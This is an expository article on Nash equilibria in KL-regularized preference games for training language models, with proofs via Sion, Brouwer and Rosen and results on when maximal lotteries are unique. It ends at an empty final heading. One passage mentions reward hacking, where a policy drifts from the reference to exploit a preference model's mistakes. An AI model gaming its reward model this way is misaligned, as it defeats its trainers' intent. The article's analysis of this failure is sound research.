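# Existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibria in KL-regularized preference games

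## Preference games, reference policies and the KL penalty

In a preference game, two players answer the same question. Each player chooses a probability distribution over possible answers and earns the probability that people prefer its answer to the other player's. Voting theorists have studied games of this kind since the 1960s. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed training large language models towards the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Their version, which adds a penalty for moving away from an existing model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is called a KL-regularized preference game. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium in a game that may otherwise have many.

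### Responses, policies and preferences

A prompt x is the question or instruction that a user gives to a language model. A response y is one possible output, and the response space Y is the set of all possible responses. If response length is capped, Y is finite, though extremely large. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over Y. A language model is a policy, since it can give different responses to the same prompt. For a fixed prompt, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each response, that sum to 1.

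The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, ask only one thing of it, antisymmetry:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y).

P(y ≻ y) must then equal 1/2. The margin is P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, which is positive when y beats y'. Two distinct responses tie when their margin is zero.

Antisymmetry is a weak condition, and in particular it does not put the responses in an order. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does assume an order. It fits a reward model that gives each response a single score, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with a higher score wins more than half of its comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁. Yet a cycle can arise among people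 who are each perfectly consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| Second person | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Third person | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. Each of these preferences has probability 2/3. Every response loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, which is the voting theorists' term for a response that beats all the rest. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), written with the ranking of search results in mind, points out that comparison problems without a Condorcet winner come up regularly in practice.

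### The game and its equilibrium

Even when every response loses to some other response, a mixture of responses may not lose to any. For two policies π and π', P(π ≻ π') is the average preference for a response drawn from π over one drawn independently from π'. In the preference game, one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other chooses π' and receives P(π' ≻ π). The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Its Nash equilibria are therefore its saddle points, the pairs (π, π') at which π maximizes P(π ≻ π') with π' held fixed and π' minimizes it with π held fixed.

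In the cycle, if both players always answer y₁, each wins half the time, but either could switch to y₃ and win two thirds of the time, so the pair is not an equilibrium. If both instead choose each response with probability 1/3, the pair is an equilibrium. Against this uniform mixture, y₁ wins 1/2 of its comparisons with itself, 2/3 of those with y₂ and 1/3 of those with y₃, which averages to 1/2. The same average holds for y₂ and y₃, so neither player can gain by switching.

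A policy with at least an even chance against every other policy is a maximal lottery. The term comes from voting theory, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965. Dudík and colleagues arrived at the same object through machine learning and named it the von Neumann winner. A maximal lottery exists for every preference function on finitely many responses. If one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery is unique and puts all its probability on that response, so it mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner.

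Munos and colleagues applied this to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Their method first trains a preference model to estimate P(y ≻ y'), then searches for the equilibrium of the game this model defines. They favour the equilibrium partly because it changes gradually as the population changes. In their example, three groups of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent: the first prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, a reward model scores y₁ slightly above the rest, and training against that score produces a model that always answers y₁. If the first group is instead slightly larger than the other two, the trained model always answers y₂. The equilibrium for the 30/35/35 split gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and a small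 shift in the population changes these probabilities only slightly.

### The penalty

Trainers seldom play the game in this bare form. They start from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and charge each player for departing from it. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence,

KL(π||μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

with natural logarithms, a sum over all responses, and 0 log 0 counted as 0. In words, it is the average of log(π/μ) under π. Say there are two responses and μ gives each probability 0.5, while π gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(π||μ) = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The divergence is zero only if π = μ. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two policies matters: in this example KL(μ||π) comes to 0.511.

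In the regularized game the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π||μ) + τKL(π'||μ),

where the penalty weight τ is a positive number. (Other papers write β, α or 1/η for it.) The last term looks odd, since it credits the first player with the opponent's penalty. It has no effect on the first player's choice, because the first player does not control π'. Its purpose is bookkeeping: with it, the two payoffs still add up to 1 and the game stays constant-sum.

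For example, suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the first of the two responses and the opponent stays at μ. The policy (0.9, 0.1) then wins 58 per cent of comparisons. With τ = 0.1 its payoff is 0.58 − 0.037 = 0.543, which is higher than the 0.5 the player would get by also staying at μ. With τ = 0.5 the payoff drops to 0.396, so the player would do better to stay at μ.

Trainers give up some of the 58 per cent mostly because they do not trust the preference model everywhere. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue that a preference model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy. A policy that moves far enough from the reference can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient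 Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, list this failure, known as reward hacking, along with loss of diversity and hallucinated text among the results of maximizing preference without restraint. Munos and colleagues add another reason, which applies when trainers already know the reference policy to be safe.

The equilibrium of the regularized game is in general not a maximal lottery of the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats this gap as an unavoidable bias. The effect of a given τ also depends on the KL divergence between policies, which can be very large when the policies are over whole texts. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model. Even at τ = 0.01, a divergence of that size would incur a penalty of about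 4.6, while the preference term never exceeds 1.

### When both policies leave the support of the reference

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. If π uses a response that μ excludes, the sum for KL(π||μ) contains a division by zero and the divergence is infinite. This is not a problem for a single player, because the infinite penalty only deters the player from using that response. If both players use excluded responses, however, the payoff is undefined. For example, suppose μ covers only y₁ and y₂, and both players give y₃ a probability of 1%. The payoff is then a number between 0 and 1, minus infinity, plus infinity. This has no defined value, and a game with undefined payoffs cannot have a well-defined equilibrium.

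The remedy is to restrict both players to policies whose support lies inside the support of μ. Neither player loses anything by this. If the opponent's penalty is dropped from the payoff, as Munos and colleagues do in their proof, any policy that puts probability outside the support of μ earns minus infinity whatever the opponent does, while μ itself earns at least 0. On a finite response space, the restriction also makes every divergence finite, as *IncentRL* (2026) notes. KL(π||μ) is then at most log(1/m), where m is the smallest positive probability that μ gives to any response. This bound does not carry over to infinite spaces.

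Ye and colleagues admit only policies with the same support as the reference. Read strictly, this excludes any policy that assigns zero probability to a response in the support of μ. The looser condition is more convenient because it makes the set of permitted policies closed, which the existence proofs need. The choice does not affect the answer, because the equilibrium gives positive probability to every response in the support of μ.

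*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the practical consequence of this restriction as a smaller set of candidates. A response that μ excludes stays excluded however popular it is and however small τ is. In the three-person example, a reference that omits y₃ breaks the cycle and leaves only y₁ and y₂. y₁ then wins with probability 2/3, even though two of the three people would have preferred y₃ to y₁. This exclusion depends on the order of the arguments in KL(π||μ). *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies the reverse order, KL(μ||π), under which the penalty for leaving the support is finite. If μ is (1, 0) and π is (0.9, 0.1), KL(π||μ) is infinite and KL(μ||π) is about 0.105.

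### Exactly one equilibrium

The central result is that the regularized game has a unique Nash equilibrium (Munos and colleagues, Proposition 1). Both players use the same policy in this equilibrium, because swapping their policies also gives an equilibrium, and there is only one. This suits the application because trainers want a single model at the end.

The proposition claims that there is at least one equilibrium (existence) and at most one (uniqueness). Existence follows from the general shape of the payoff and holds on a finite response space with or without the penalty, while uniqueness comes from the penalty.

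A game may have no equilibrium if players cannot mix. In the three-response cycle, suppose each player must choose a single response. The best reply to y₁ is y₃, the best reply to y₃ is y₂, and the best reply to y₂ is y₁, so no pair of choices is stable, and a training method that keeps moving to the best reply cycles forever. Progress also becomes hard to define. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, comes within a KL divergence of 8/(τ²(T + 1)) of the equilibrium after T steps, but this guarantee is meaningless if no equilibrium exists. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) names three successors to Nash-MD that aim at the same equilibrium, and they also depend on its existence.

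If a game has more than one equilibrium, the one that training reaches may depend on the run. In the extreme case of a game with two responses that tie, every policy is an equilibrium and a training method may stop where it starts. Chen and colleagues study a method that trains without the penalty, in games where some equilibrium uses every response. They show that if the method converges, it converges to the equilibrium closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. Two teams with identical preference data and different starting models can therefore finish with different policies, neither of which beats the other. Convergence to a single policy also needs a separate proof, because strategies can get ever closer to the set of equilibria while drifting along it without end. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) explains this problem and rules it out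 for the method it analyses.

The starting model still affects the target policy under the KL penalty, because it usually serves as μ, which is part of the game's definition. Once trainers have fixed the preference function, μ and τ, the target is the same for every initialization, learning rate and random seed.

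## Why an equilibrium exists when responses are finite

Suppose the first player must announce its policy before the second player chooses. The second player will pick the reply that hurts the first player most, so the first player should announce the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, called the max-min. If the second player announces first instead, it will choose the policy that minimizes the first player's best possible payoff, called the min-max. The first player does at least as well replying as announcing, so the max-min is never larger than the min-max. If the two are equal, and the first player has a policy that attains the max-min and the second has one that attains the min-max, then neither player gains from knowing the other's policy in advance, and those two policies form an equilibrium.

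### The gap that mixing closes

In the three-response cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. If players may use only single responses, a player who announces y₁ will face y₃ and win 1/3 of the time. Announcing y₂ or y₃ is no better, so the max-min is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the min-max is 2/3. The difference of 1/3 is the advantage of choosing second. No pair of single responses is stable, because at least one player can always switch and raise their probability of winning to 2/3.

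Allowing mixed strategies removes the gap between the max-min and the min-max. If the first player announces the uniform mixture, they win half the time against every reply, so the max-min is at least 1/2. The second player can also announce the uniform mixture and hold the first player to 1/2, so the min-max is at most 1/2. Since the max-min cannot exceed the min-max, both are 1/2.

The KL penalty cannot substitute for mixing. A policy that always answers y has divergence log(1/μ(y)) from the reference. If μ is uniform over the three responses, each player's penalty is τ log 3 whichever response they choose, so the penalties cancel in the payoff and the gap stays at 1/3 for every τ.

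Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that mixing closes the gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In the form in which Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, restates the result, a payoff has a saddle point if it is bilinear and each player chooses from a finite-dimensional simplex. A simplex is the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is exactly the set of policies over n responses to a fixed prompt. Bilinear means linear in each policy while the other stays fixed, and the preference payoff has this form:

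P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) P(y ≻ y') π'(y'), summed over all pairs (y, y').

The preference game is constant-sum, and subtracting 1/2 from both payoffs makes it zero-sum without changing either player's best choice. So the unpenalized game has an equilibrium for every preference function on finitely many responses, however many cycles the preferences contain.

Mathematicians now usually prove this theorem either from linear inequalities or from a fixed-point theorem. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reports that the 1928 proof mentioned neither, and that von Neumann recognized the two connections gradually between 1928 and 1944. Both kinds of argument also work for the penalized game.

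### The premises for the penalized game

KL(π||μ) contains the terms π(y) log π(y), which are not linear in π, so the regularized payoff is not bilinear. Munos and colleagues therefore rely on Sion's more general theorem. It states that the max-min equals the min-max under four conditions:

- Both players choose from convex sets.
- Both sets are compact.
- The payoff is quasi-concave in the first player's policy and quasi-convex in the second's.
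- The payoff is upper semicontinuous in the first player's policy and lower semicontinuous in the second's.

All four hold on a finite response space if both players keep to the support of μ.

A set of policies is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The set of policies that use only responses with positive probability under μ is convex, because a mixture of two such policies also uses only those responses. The set of single responses is not convex, since it contains y₁ and y₂ but not the policy that gives each a probability of 1/2. The set of policies that a particular neural network can represent may not be convex either.

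With finitely many responses, compact means closed and bounded. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the set is bounded. It is closed because a sequence of policies that all avoid some response cannot converge to a policy that uses it. (With infinitely many responses, closed and bounded sets need not be compact.)

Requiring every response to have positive probability makes the set of strategies not closed, and the game can then have no equilibrium. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, there is no penalty, and both players must give each response a positive probability. If the players give y₁ the probabilities p and q, the first player's payoff is 0.5 + 0.2(p − q). Each player can always gain by moving its own probability of y₁ closer to 1, but can't set it to 1, so this game has no equilibrium. A player can bring its worst-case payoff arbitrarily close to 1/2 but can't make it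 equal 1/2.

The third premise concerns the shape of the payoff. The preference term is linear in each policy, so it is both concave and convex. The KL divergence is convex because the function t log t has second derivative 1/t, which is positive. This means that the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. Relative to a uniform reference on two responses, for instance, the policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each have a divergence of 0.368, while an even mixture of the two is the reference itself and has a divergence of 0. The first player's penalty enters with a minus sign, which makes the payoff concave in that player's policy, and the second player's enters with a plus sign, which makes the payoff convex in π'. These properties are stronger than Sion's theorem requires. Quasi-concavity, for example, only requires that, for every number c,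 the policies with a payoff of at least c form a convex set.

Upper semicontinuity means that when a sequence of policies converges, the payoff cannot suddenly drop at the limit below the values it was approaching. Lower semicontinuity means that it cannot suddenly jump above them. The regularized payoff is continuous, so it satisfies both. Continuity is in doubt only where a probability goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, but t log t goes to zero there, provided μ(y) is positive for every response in use. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) assumes continuity without proving it in its existence proof, which is safe under the same restriction.

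Sion gives an example in which semicontinuity is the only condition that fails. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The first player receives 0 if it picks a number below 1/2 and the second picks exactly 0, or if it picks 1/2 or more and the second picks exactly 1. In all other cases it receives 1. If the second player knows the first player's number, it can always hold the first player to 0 by picking 0 or 1, so the max-min is 0. If the first player knows the second player's number, it can always get 1, so the min-max is 1. The two values differ even though both sets are convex and compact and the payoff has the required shape, because the payoff drops at 1/2. Against an opponent who picks 1, the first player earns 1 for every number below 1/2 but 0 at 1/2 itself.

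### How the premises produce equality

Sion's proof uses a covering theorem from combinatorial topology because an average of quasi-concave payoffs need not be quasi-concave. The regularized payoff is concave in the maximizing player's policy and convex in the minimizing player's, so an older and simpler argument by Kneser and Fan is enough.

If c is any number above the max-min, every policy π has a reply that keeps its payoff below c. Because the payoff is upper semicontinuous, the same reply keeps the payoff of every policy close to π below c. The set of policies is compact, so there is a finite list of replies such that every policy's payoff is below c against at least one of them.

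Each π has a vector of payoffs, one for each reply on the list. No π earns c or more against every reply, and because the payoff is concave, no average of these vectors has every entry at least c either. A plane therefore separates the averages from the region where every entry is at least c. The plane's slope gives a fixed set of weights on the replies, and under these weights every π has an average payoff of at most c.

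The second player can mix the listed replies in these proportions. Because the payoff is convex in π', the payoff of any π against this mixture is at most its weighted average payoff against the listed replies, which is at most c. The min-max is therefore at most c. Since c could be any number above the max-min, the two must be equal.

An equilibrium also needs policies that attain the two values. Shani and colleagues use semicontinuity to show that such policies exist. The worst-case payoff of π is a minimum of upper semicontinuous functions, so it is also upper semicontinuous and reaches its maximum on a compact set. Therefore, at least one max-min policy exists.

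### A player against itself

The minimax theorem does not give the value of the game, or say whether the two players use the same policy. Both answers follow from symmetry, in an argument that Shani and colleagues spell out. Write V(π, π') for the first player's regularized payoff. When a policy plays against itself, each side wins half the time and the penalties cancel, so

V(π, π) = 1/2 for every π.

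A player who announces π might face π in reply, so its worst case is at most 1/2. This holds for every π, and the max-min is therefore at most 1/2. In the other direction, a first player who hears π' can copy it and earn 1/2, so the min-max is at least 1/2. Together,

1/2 ≥ max-min = min-max ≥ 1/2,

and the value of the game is 1/2.

Let π* be any max-min policy. It earns at least 1/2 against every opponent. The payoffs add up to 1, so every opponent of π* earns at most 1/2, which is what π* earns against itself. Neither player can gain by switching away from π*, so (π*, π*) is an equilibrium.

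With τ = 0 this becomes a statement about linear inequalities. For every preference function on finitely many responses, some policy satisfies

Σ π(y) P(y ≻ y') ≥ 1/2 for every single response y',

where the sum runs over y. Checking single responses is enough, because the result against a mixture is an average of the results against its parts. The solutions are the maximal lotteries, and a computer can find one by linear programming.

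With a positive τ, the guarantee applies to the payoff after penalties and not to the share of comparisons won. Rearranging V(π*, π') ≥ 1/2 gives

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τKL(π*||μ) − τKL(π'||μ).

The win rate of π* against the reference policy μ is at least one half plus π*'s own penalty, but it may be below one half against a policy much further from μ.

### The best response to a fixed opponent

The fixed-point proof starts from a formula for one player's best reply. Hold π' fixed and let r(y) = P(y ≻ π') be the probability that y beats a response drawn from π'. The opponent's penalty is now a constant, so the first player maximizes

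Σ π(y) r(y) − τKL(π||μ).

The solution is

B(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses an identity for reward models that proves this formula without calculus. Here r takes the place of the reward. Taking logarithms in the definition of B gives r(y) = τ log(B(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this for r(y), the player's objective becomes

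τ log Z − τKL(π||B).

Z does not depend on π, and KL(π||B) is zero if π = B and positive otherwise, so B is the only best response. Its payoff is τ log Z before the opponent's penalty is added.

In the earlier two-response example, the reference μ is uniform and 70 per cent of people prefer y₁. Whatever the opponent does, r(y₁) exceeds r(y₂) by 0.2, so the best response gives y₁ exp(0.2/τ) times the probability of y₂. With τ = 0.5 this is about (0.599, 0.401), and its payoff against the reference is 0.510, slightly more than the 0.5 from staying at μ. Since this policy is the best response to every opponent, both players use it in equilibrium. It wins only 42 per cent of comparisons with a policy that always answers y₁, but that policy incurs a penalty of 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347.

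The formula also shows why an equilibrium gives positive probability to every response in the support of μ. Since r(y) lies between 0 and 1, the ratio B(y)/μ(y) lies between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ). At τ = 0.5, this means each response's probability is between about 1/7.4 and 7.4 times its probability under μ.

### An equilibrium as a fixed point

The second player's best response has the same form. It minimizes P(π ≻ π') + τKL(π'||μ), which puts −P(π ≻ y)/τ in the exponent. By antisymmetry this equals (P(y ≻ π) − 1)/τ, and the constant −1/τ cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) use this symmetry to reduce the problem from finding a pair of policies to finding one. If a policy is the best response to itself, two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

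Brouwer's fixed-point theorem supplies that policy. It states that a continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here the set contains the policies within the support of μ, and the map sends each policy π' to its best response B. The map is continuous because r(y) is linear in π', the exponential function is continuous, and Z is at least 1, so the division causes no trouble. Some policy π* therefore satisfies

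π*(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z*,

where Z* again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the three-response cycle with μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ = 0.5, the solution is approximately (0.592, 0.178, 0.230). Because the reference puts the most weight on y₁, the probability of y₃, which beats y₁, rises above its reference value of 0.2, and the probability of y₂, which loses to y₁, falls below 0.2.

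Repeatedly replacing a policy with its best response finds this solution within a few rounds. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that this method works in general, and the method can fail. For example, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.05, the uniform mixture is an equilibrium of the cycle, but the best response to the nearby policy (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) is about (0.344, 0.301, 0.355), which is almost twice as far from the uniform mixture.

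Economists call this kind of fixed point a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to model people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. Each player responds noisily to expected payoffs and assumes that the others do the same, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of these responses. In the common logit version, a player chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. If μ is uniform, the equation for π* is the logit condition with λ = 1/τ. Otherwise, μ also weights the options. The mathematics is the same, but McKelvey and Palfrey's players deviate from the best option by mistake, whereas a player in the regularized game spreads its probability on purpose, because the added KL penalty for concentrating it would exceed the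 gain in expected payoff.

### What each proof assumes and delivers

Munos and colleagues also prove existence using a theorem on concave games that Rosen published in 1965. In a concave game, each player chooses a policy from a compact convex set, and each player's payoff is continuous in all the policies and concave in that player's own. Rosen proved that every such game has an equilibrium, for any number of players and whether or not the payoffs sum to a constant. To apply the theorem, Munos and colleagues drop the opponent's penalty from each player's payoff, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Rosen also gave a stronger condition under which the equilibrium is unique.

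| Proof | Condition on the payoffs | Covers τ = 0? | Needs a constant sum? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Bilinear | Yes, and only that case | Yes | A saddle point |
| Sion, with symmetry | Concave in one policy, convex in the other, semicontinuous | Yes | Yes | Value 1/2; any max-min policy paired with itself is an equilibrium |
| Brouwer | Linear in the player's own policy, minus a KL penalty | No | No | An explicit equation for the equilibrium, and its support |
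| Rosen | Continuous, and concave in the player's own policy | Yes | No | An equilibrium, possibly with different policies for the two players |

The Brouwer proof fails at τ = 0 because the best response is no longer a continuous function. In the cycle, a small change near the uniform mixture can switch the best response from always y₁ to always y₂, and every policy is a best response to the uniform mixture. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem still proves that an equilibrium exists, because it allows a set of best responses instead of a single one, but this proof doesn't give the explicit equation.

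If the preference function is not antisymmetric, the minimax argument fails because one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The Brouwer proof still works if the map takes a pair of policies and returns each player's best response to the other. This map has a fixed point, but the two players may use different policies and the value need not be 1/2. Brouwer's theorem does not limit the number of fixed points, so it does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

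## Many equilibria without the penalty: ties and other causes

Without the penalty, the equilibrium policies are the maximal lotteries. With M(y, y') as the margin of y over y', the inequalities that define them become

Σ π(y) M(y, y') ≥ 0 for every response y',

where the sum runs over y. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves the solutions unchanged, so the margins can be in probabilities, percentage points or votes.

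If two policies satisfy these inequalities, so does every mixture of the two, because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. The set of maximal lotteries is therefore convex, so a game has either one maximal lottery or infinitely many. A preference game therefore cannot have exactly three equilibria, as some other two-player games do. Because there are finitely many inequalities, the set is a point, a line segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional shape with flat sides, and every maximal lottery is a mixture of the set's corners.

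Any two maximal lotteries tie, since each has at least an even chance of beating the other and the two chances add up to 1. The players can therefore use different maximal lotteries and still be in equilibrium. However, one maximal lottery may win more often than another against a third policy.

### Ties that matter and ties that do not

Suppose a and b tie and each beats c with probability 0.9. A policy that mixes only a and b, in any proportions, wins half its comparisons with a, half of those with b and 0.9 of those with c, so every such mixture is a maximal lottery. No maximal lottery includes c, because a policy that gives c probability s > 0 wins only 0.5 − 0.4s of its comparisons with a.

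Suppose instead that a beats both b and c with probability 0.9, and that b and c tie. Then a is a Condorcet winner, so the only maximal lottery is to answer a every time, and the tie between b and c has no effect.

A tie need not create multiple maximal lotteries, even when it is between responses that a maximal lottery uses. For example, in a ring of five responses where each beats the next by the same margin and ties with the two that are not its neighbours, five of the ten pairs are ties, but the uniform mixture is the only maximal lottery. Any maximal lottery π ties with the uniform mixture, so its margins against the five responses average zero. None of these margins is negative, so all are zero. The margin against each response is proportional to the probability of the response before it minus that of the response after it, so those two probabilities are equal. Moving round the ring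 two places at a time reaches all five responses, so all five probabilities are equal and π is uniform.

In a ring of four responses, moving two places reaches only the opposite response, so the two opposite pairs can have different probabilities. Both (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and the uniform mixture are maximal lotteries. The difference between four and five responses is an example of a general rule about odd and even numbers.

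### Several maximal lotteries without a tie

No two responses tie in the following game. Each row gives one response's margins over the others, in units of ten percentage points above 50 per cent, so 1 means the response wins 60 per cent of comparisons and 2 means it wins 70 per cent.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
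| c | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The policies (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4) both break even against every response. For example, the first has an average margin of (−2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0 against d, and the second has an average margin of −1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 0 against c. Every mixture of the two policies is therefore a maximal lottery, and there are no others.

The game contains two cycles. In one, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In the other, d takes the place of c. Since d loses to b and c by 1 each but beats a by 2, it breaks even against the equal mixture of a, b and c. This tie depends on d beating a exactly 70 per cent of the time. At 71 per cent, the only maximal lottery would be about (0.244, 0.512, 0, 0.244), and at 69 per cent it would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

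Ties are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a game to have several maximal lotteries.

### What multiplicity requires

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, gives a more accurate criterion. If a game has only one maximal lottery, that policy must win more than half its comparisons with every response it does not use. The proof uses Raghavan's equalizer theorem (1994), which implies that if a response in a preference game ties with every maximal lottery, at least one maximal lottery uses it. So if π were the only maximal lottery and tied with a response it did not use, another maximal lottery would have to use that response, contradicting π's uniqueness.

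Beating every unused response is necessary for a maximal lottery to be the only one, but it is not sufficient. In the game where a and b tie at the top, the policy that always answers a fails this criterion because it does not beat the unused response b. In the four-response game without ties, the equal mixture of a, b and c fails because it does not beat d. In the ring of four, the uniform mixture meets the criterion because it leaves no response unused, but it is not the only maximal lottery.

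Brandl also shows that any game with more than one maximal lottery contains an even-sized group of responses whose margin table has determinant zero. In such a game, some maximal lottery π ties with every response it uses and with at least one response it does not use. Weighting the rows by π therefore gives a row of zeros, both in the table of margins among the used responses and in the same table with the extra response added, so both tables have determinant zero. Their sizes differ by one, so one of them has an even number of responses.

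For two responses with margin m, the determinant is m², which is zero only if they tie. For four responses, it is the square of

M(a, b)M(c, d) − M(a, c)M(b, d) + M(a, d)M(b, c).

In the four-response game above, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The only even-sized groups in a three-response game are pairs, so it can have several maximal lotteries only if two responses tie. Four is the smallest number of responses that allows several maximal lotteries without a tie.

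### Odd panels

Some kinds of preference game always have exactly one maximal lottery. In a tournament game, every response beats or loses to every other by the same margin, as in rock-paper-scissors. Brandl credits Fisher and Ryan (1992) with the proof that every tournament game has a unique maximal lottery, and *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) also proves this. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) extended the result to every game in which the margins between distinct responses are all odd integers.

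Their theorem follows from the determinant criterion because adding and subtracting an odd number of odd terms can't give zero. With four responses, the expression above has three terms, each a product of odd numbers and therefore odd. With 2k responses, the corresponding expression has 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2k − 1) such terms, which is also an odd number. So no even-sized group has determinant zero, and there is only one maximal lottery. The theorem doesn't cover the four-response game without ties because one of its margins is 2, an even number.

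The main application is to voting. If an odd number of people each have a strict preference between every two responses, every vote margin is odd. A panel of five can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives margins of 5, 3 or 1. The panel size can vary between pairs, as long as it is always odd. For example, a 2–1 vote on one pair gives a relative margin of 1/3 and a 4–1 vote on another gives 3/5, and multiplying both by 15 gives 5 and 9, which are odd. If a single grader judges each pair, the result is a tournament game. Le Breton (2006), in *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Integer Payoffs*, generalized the theorem further, replacing oddness with a broader condition on the remainders that the margins leave after division.

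An odd panel is not enough if its members can be indifferent. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give an example with three voters:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | a | b | c |
| Second voter | c | a | b |
| Third voter | b | a and c equally | |

Here a beats b by one vote, b beats c by one vote, and a and c tie. The maximal lotteries are all the mixtures of a and c in which a has probability at least 1/2. So c can have probability up to 1/2, even though it loses to b and beats nothing. The maximal lotteries also differ in how well they do against b. Always answering a wins two thirds of comparisons with b, while an even mixture of a and c wins half.

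Trainers could restore uniqueness by forcing the third voter to choose between a and c, but the equilibrium would then depend on a choice that the voter did not care about. If the voter picks c, the three responses form a cycle and the only maximal lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. If the voter picks a, then a beats both other responses and the only maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1.

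### Why a unique maximal lottery uses an odd number of responses

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability. A preference game cannot have a unique equilibrium in which each player mixes exactly two responses, because Brandl proves that if there is only one maximal lottery, its support contains an odd number of responses.

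The proof starts from the fact that a margin table with an odd number of responses has determinant zero. Transposing a table, which turns its rows into columns, never changes its determinant. In a margin table, transposing is the same as reversing the sign of every entry, and with an odd number of rows this reverses the sign of the determinant. The determinant therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero.

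Now suppose that the only maximal lottery π uses an even number of responses, and let i be one of them. An odd number remain, so there is a list of numbers v on the remaining responses, not all zero, whose total margin against each of those responses is zero. We can take its total margin against i to be non-negative, reversing the sign of every number in v if necessary. Adding a small multiple of v to π and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives a new policy that at least breaks even against every response π uses. The new policy also beats the responses π does not use, because π beats them by a positive amount and the change is small. It differs from π because v is zero at i and π is not, so v is not a multiple of π. The new policy is therefore a second maximal lottery, which contradicts the assumption.

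If an equilibrium uses two or four responses, the game therefore has other equilibria. An equilibrium that uses an odd number of responses may or may not be unique. In the four-response game, for example, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) uses three responses and is one of infinitely many equilibria.

### How often each support occurs

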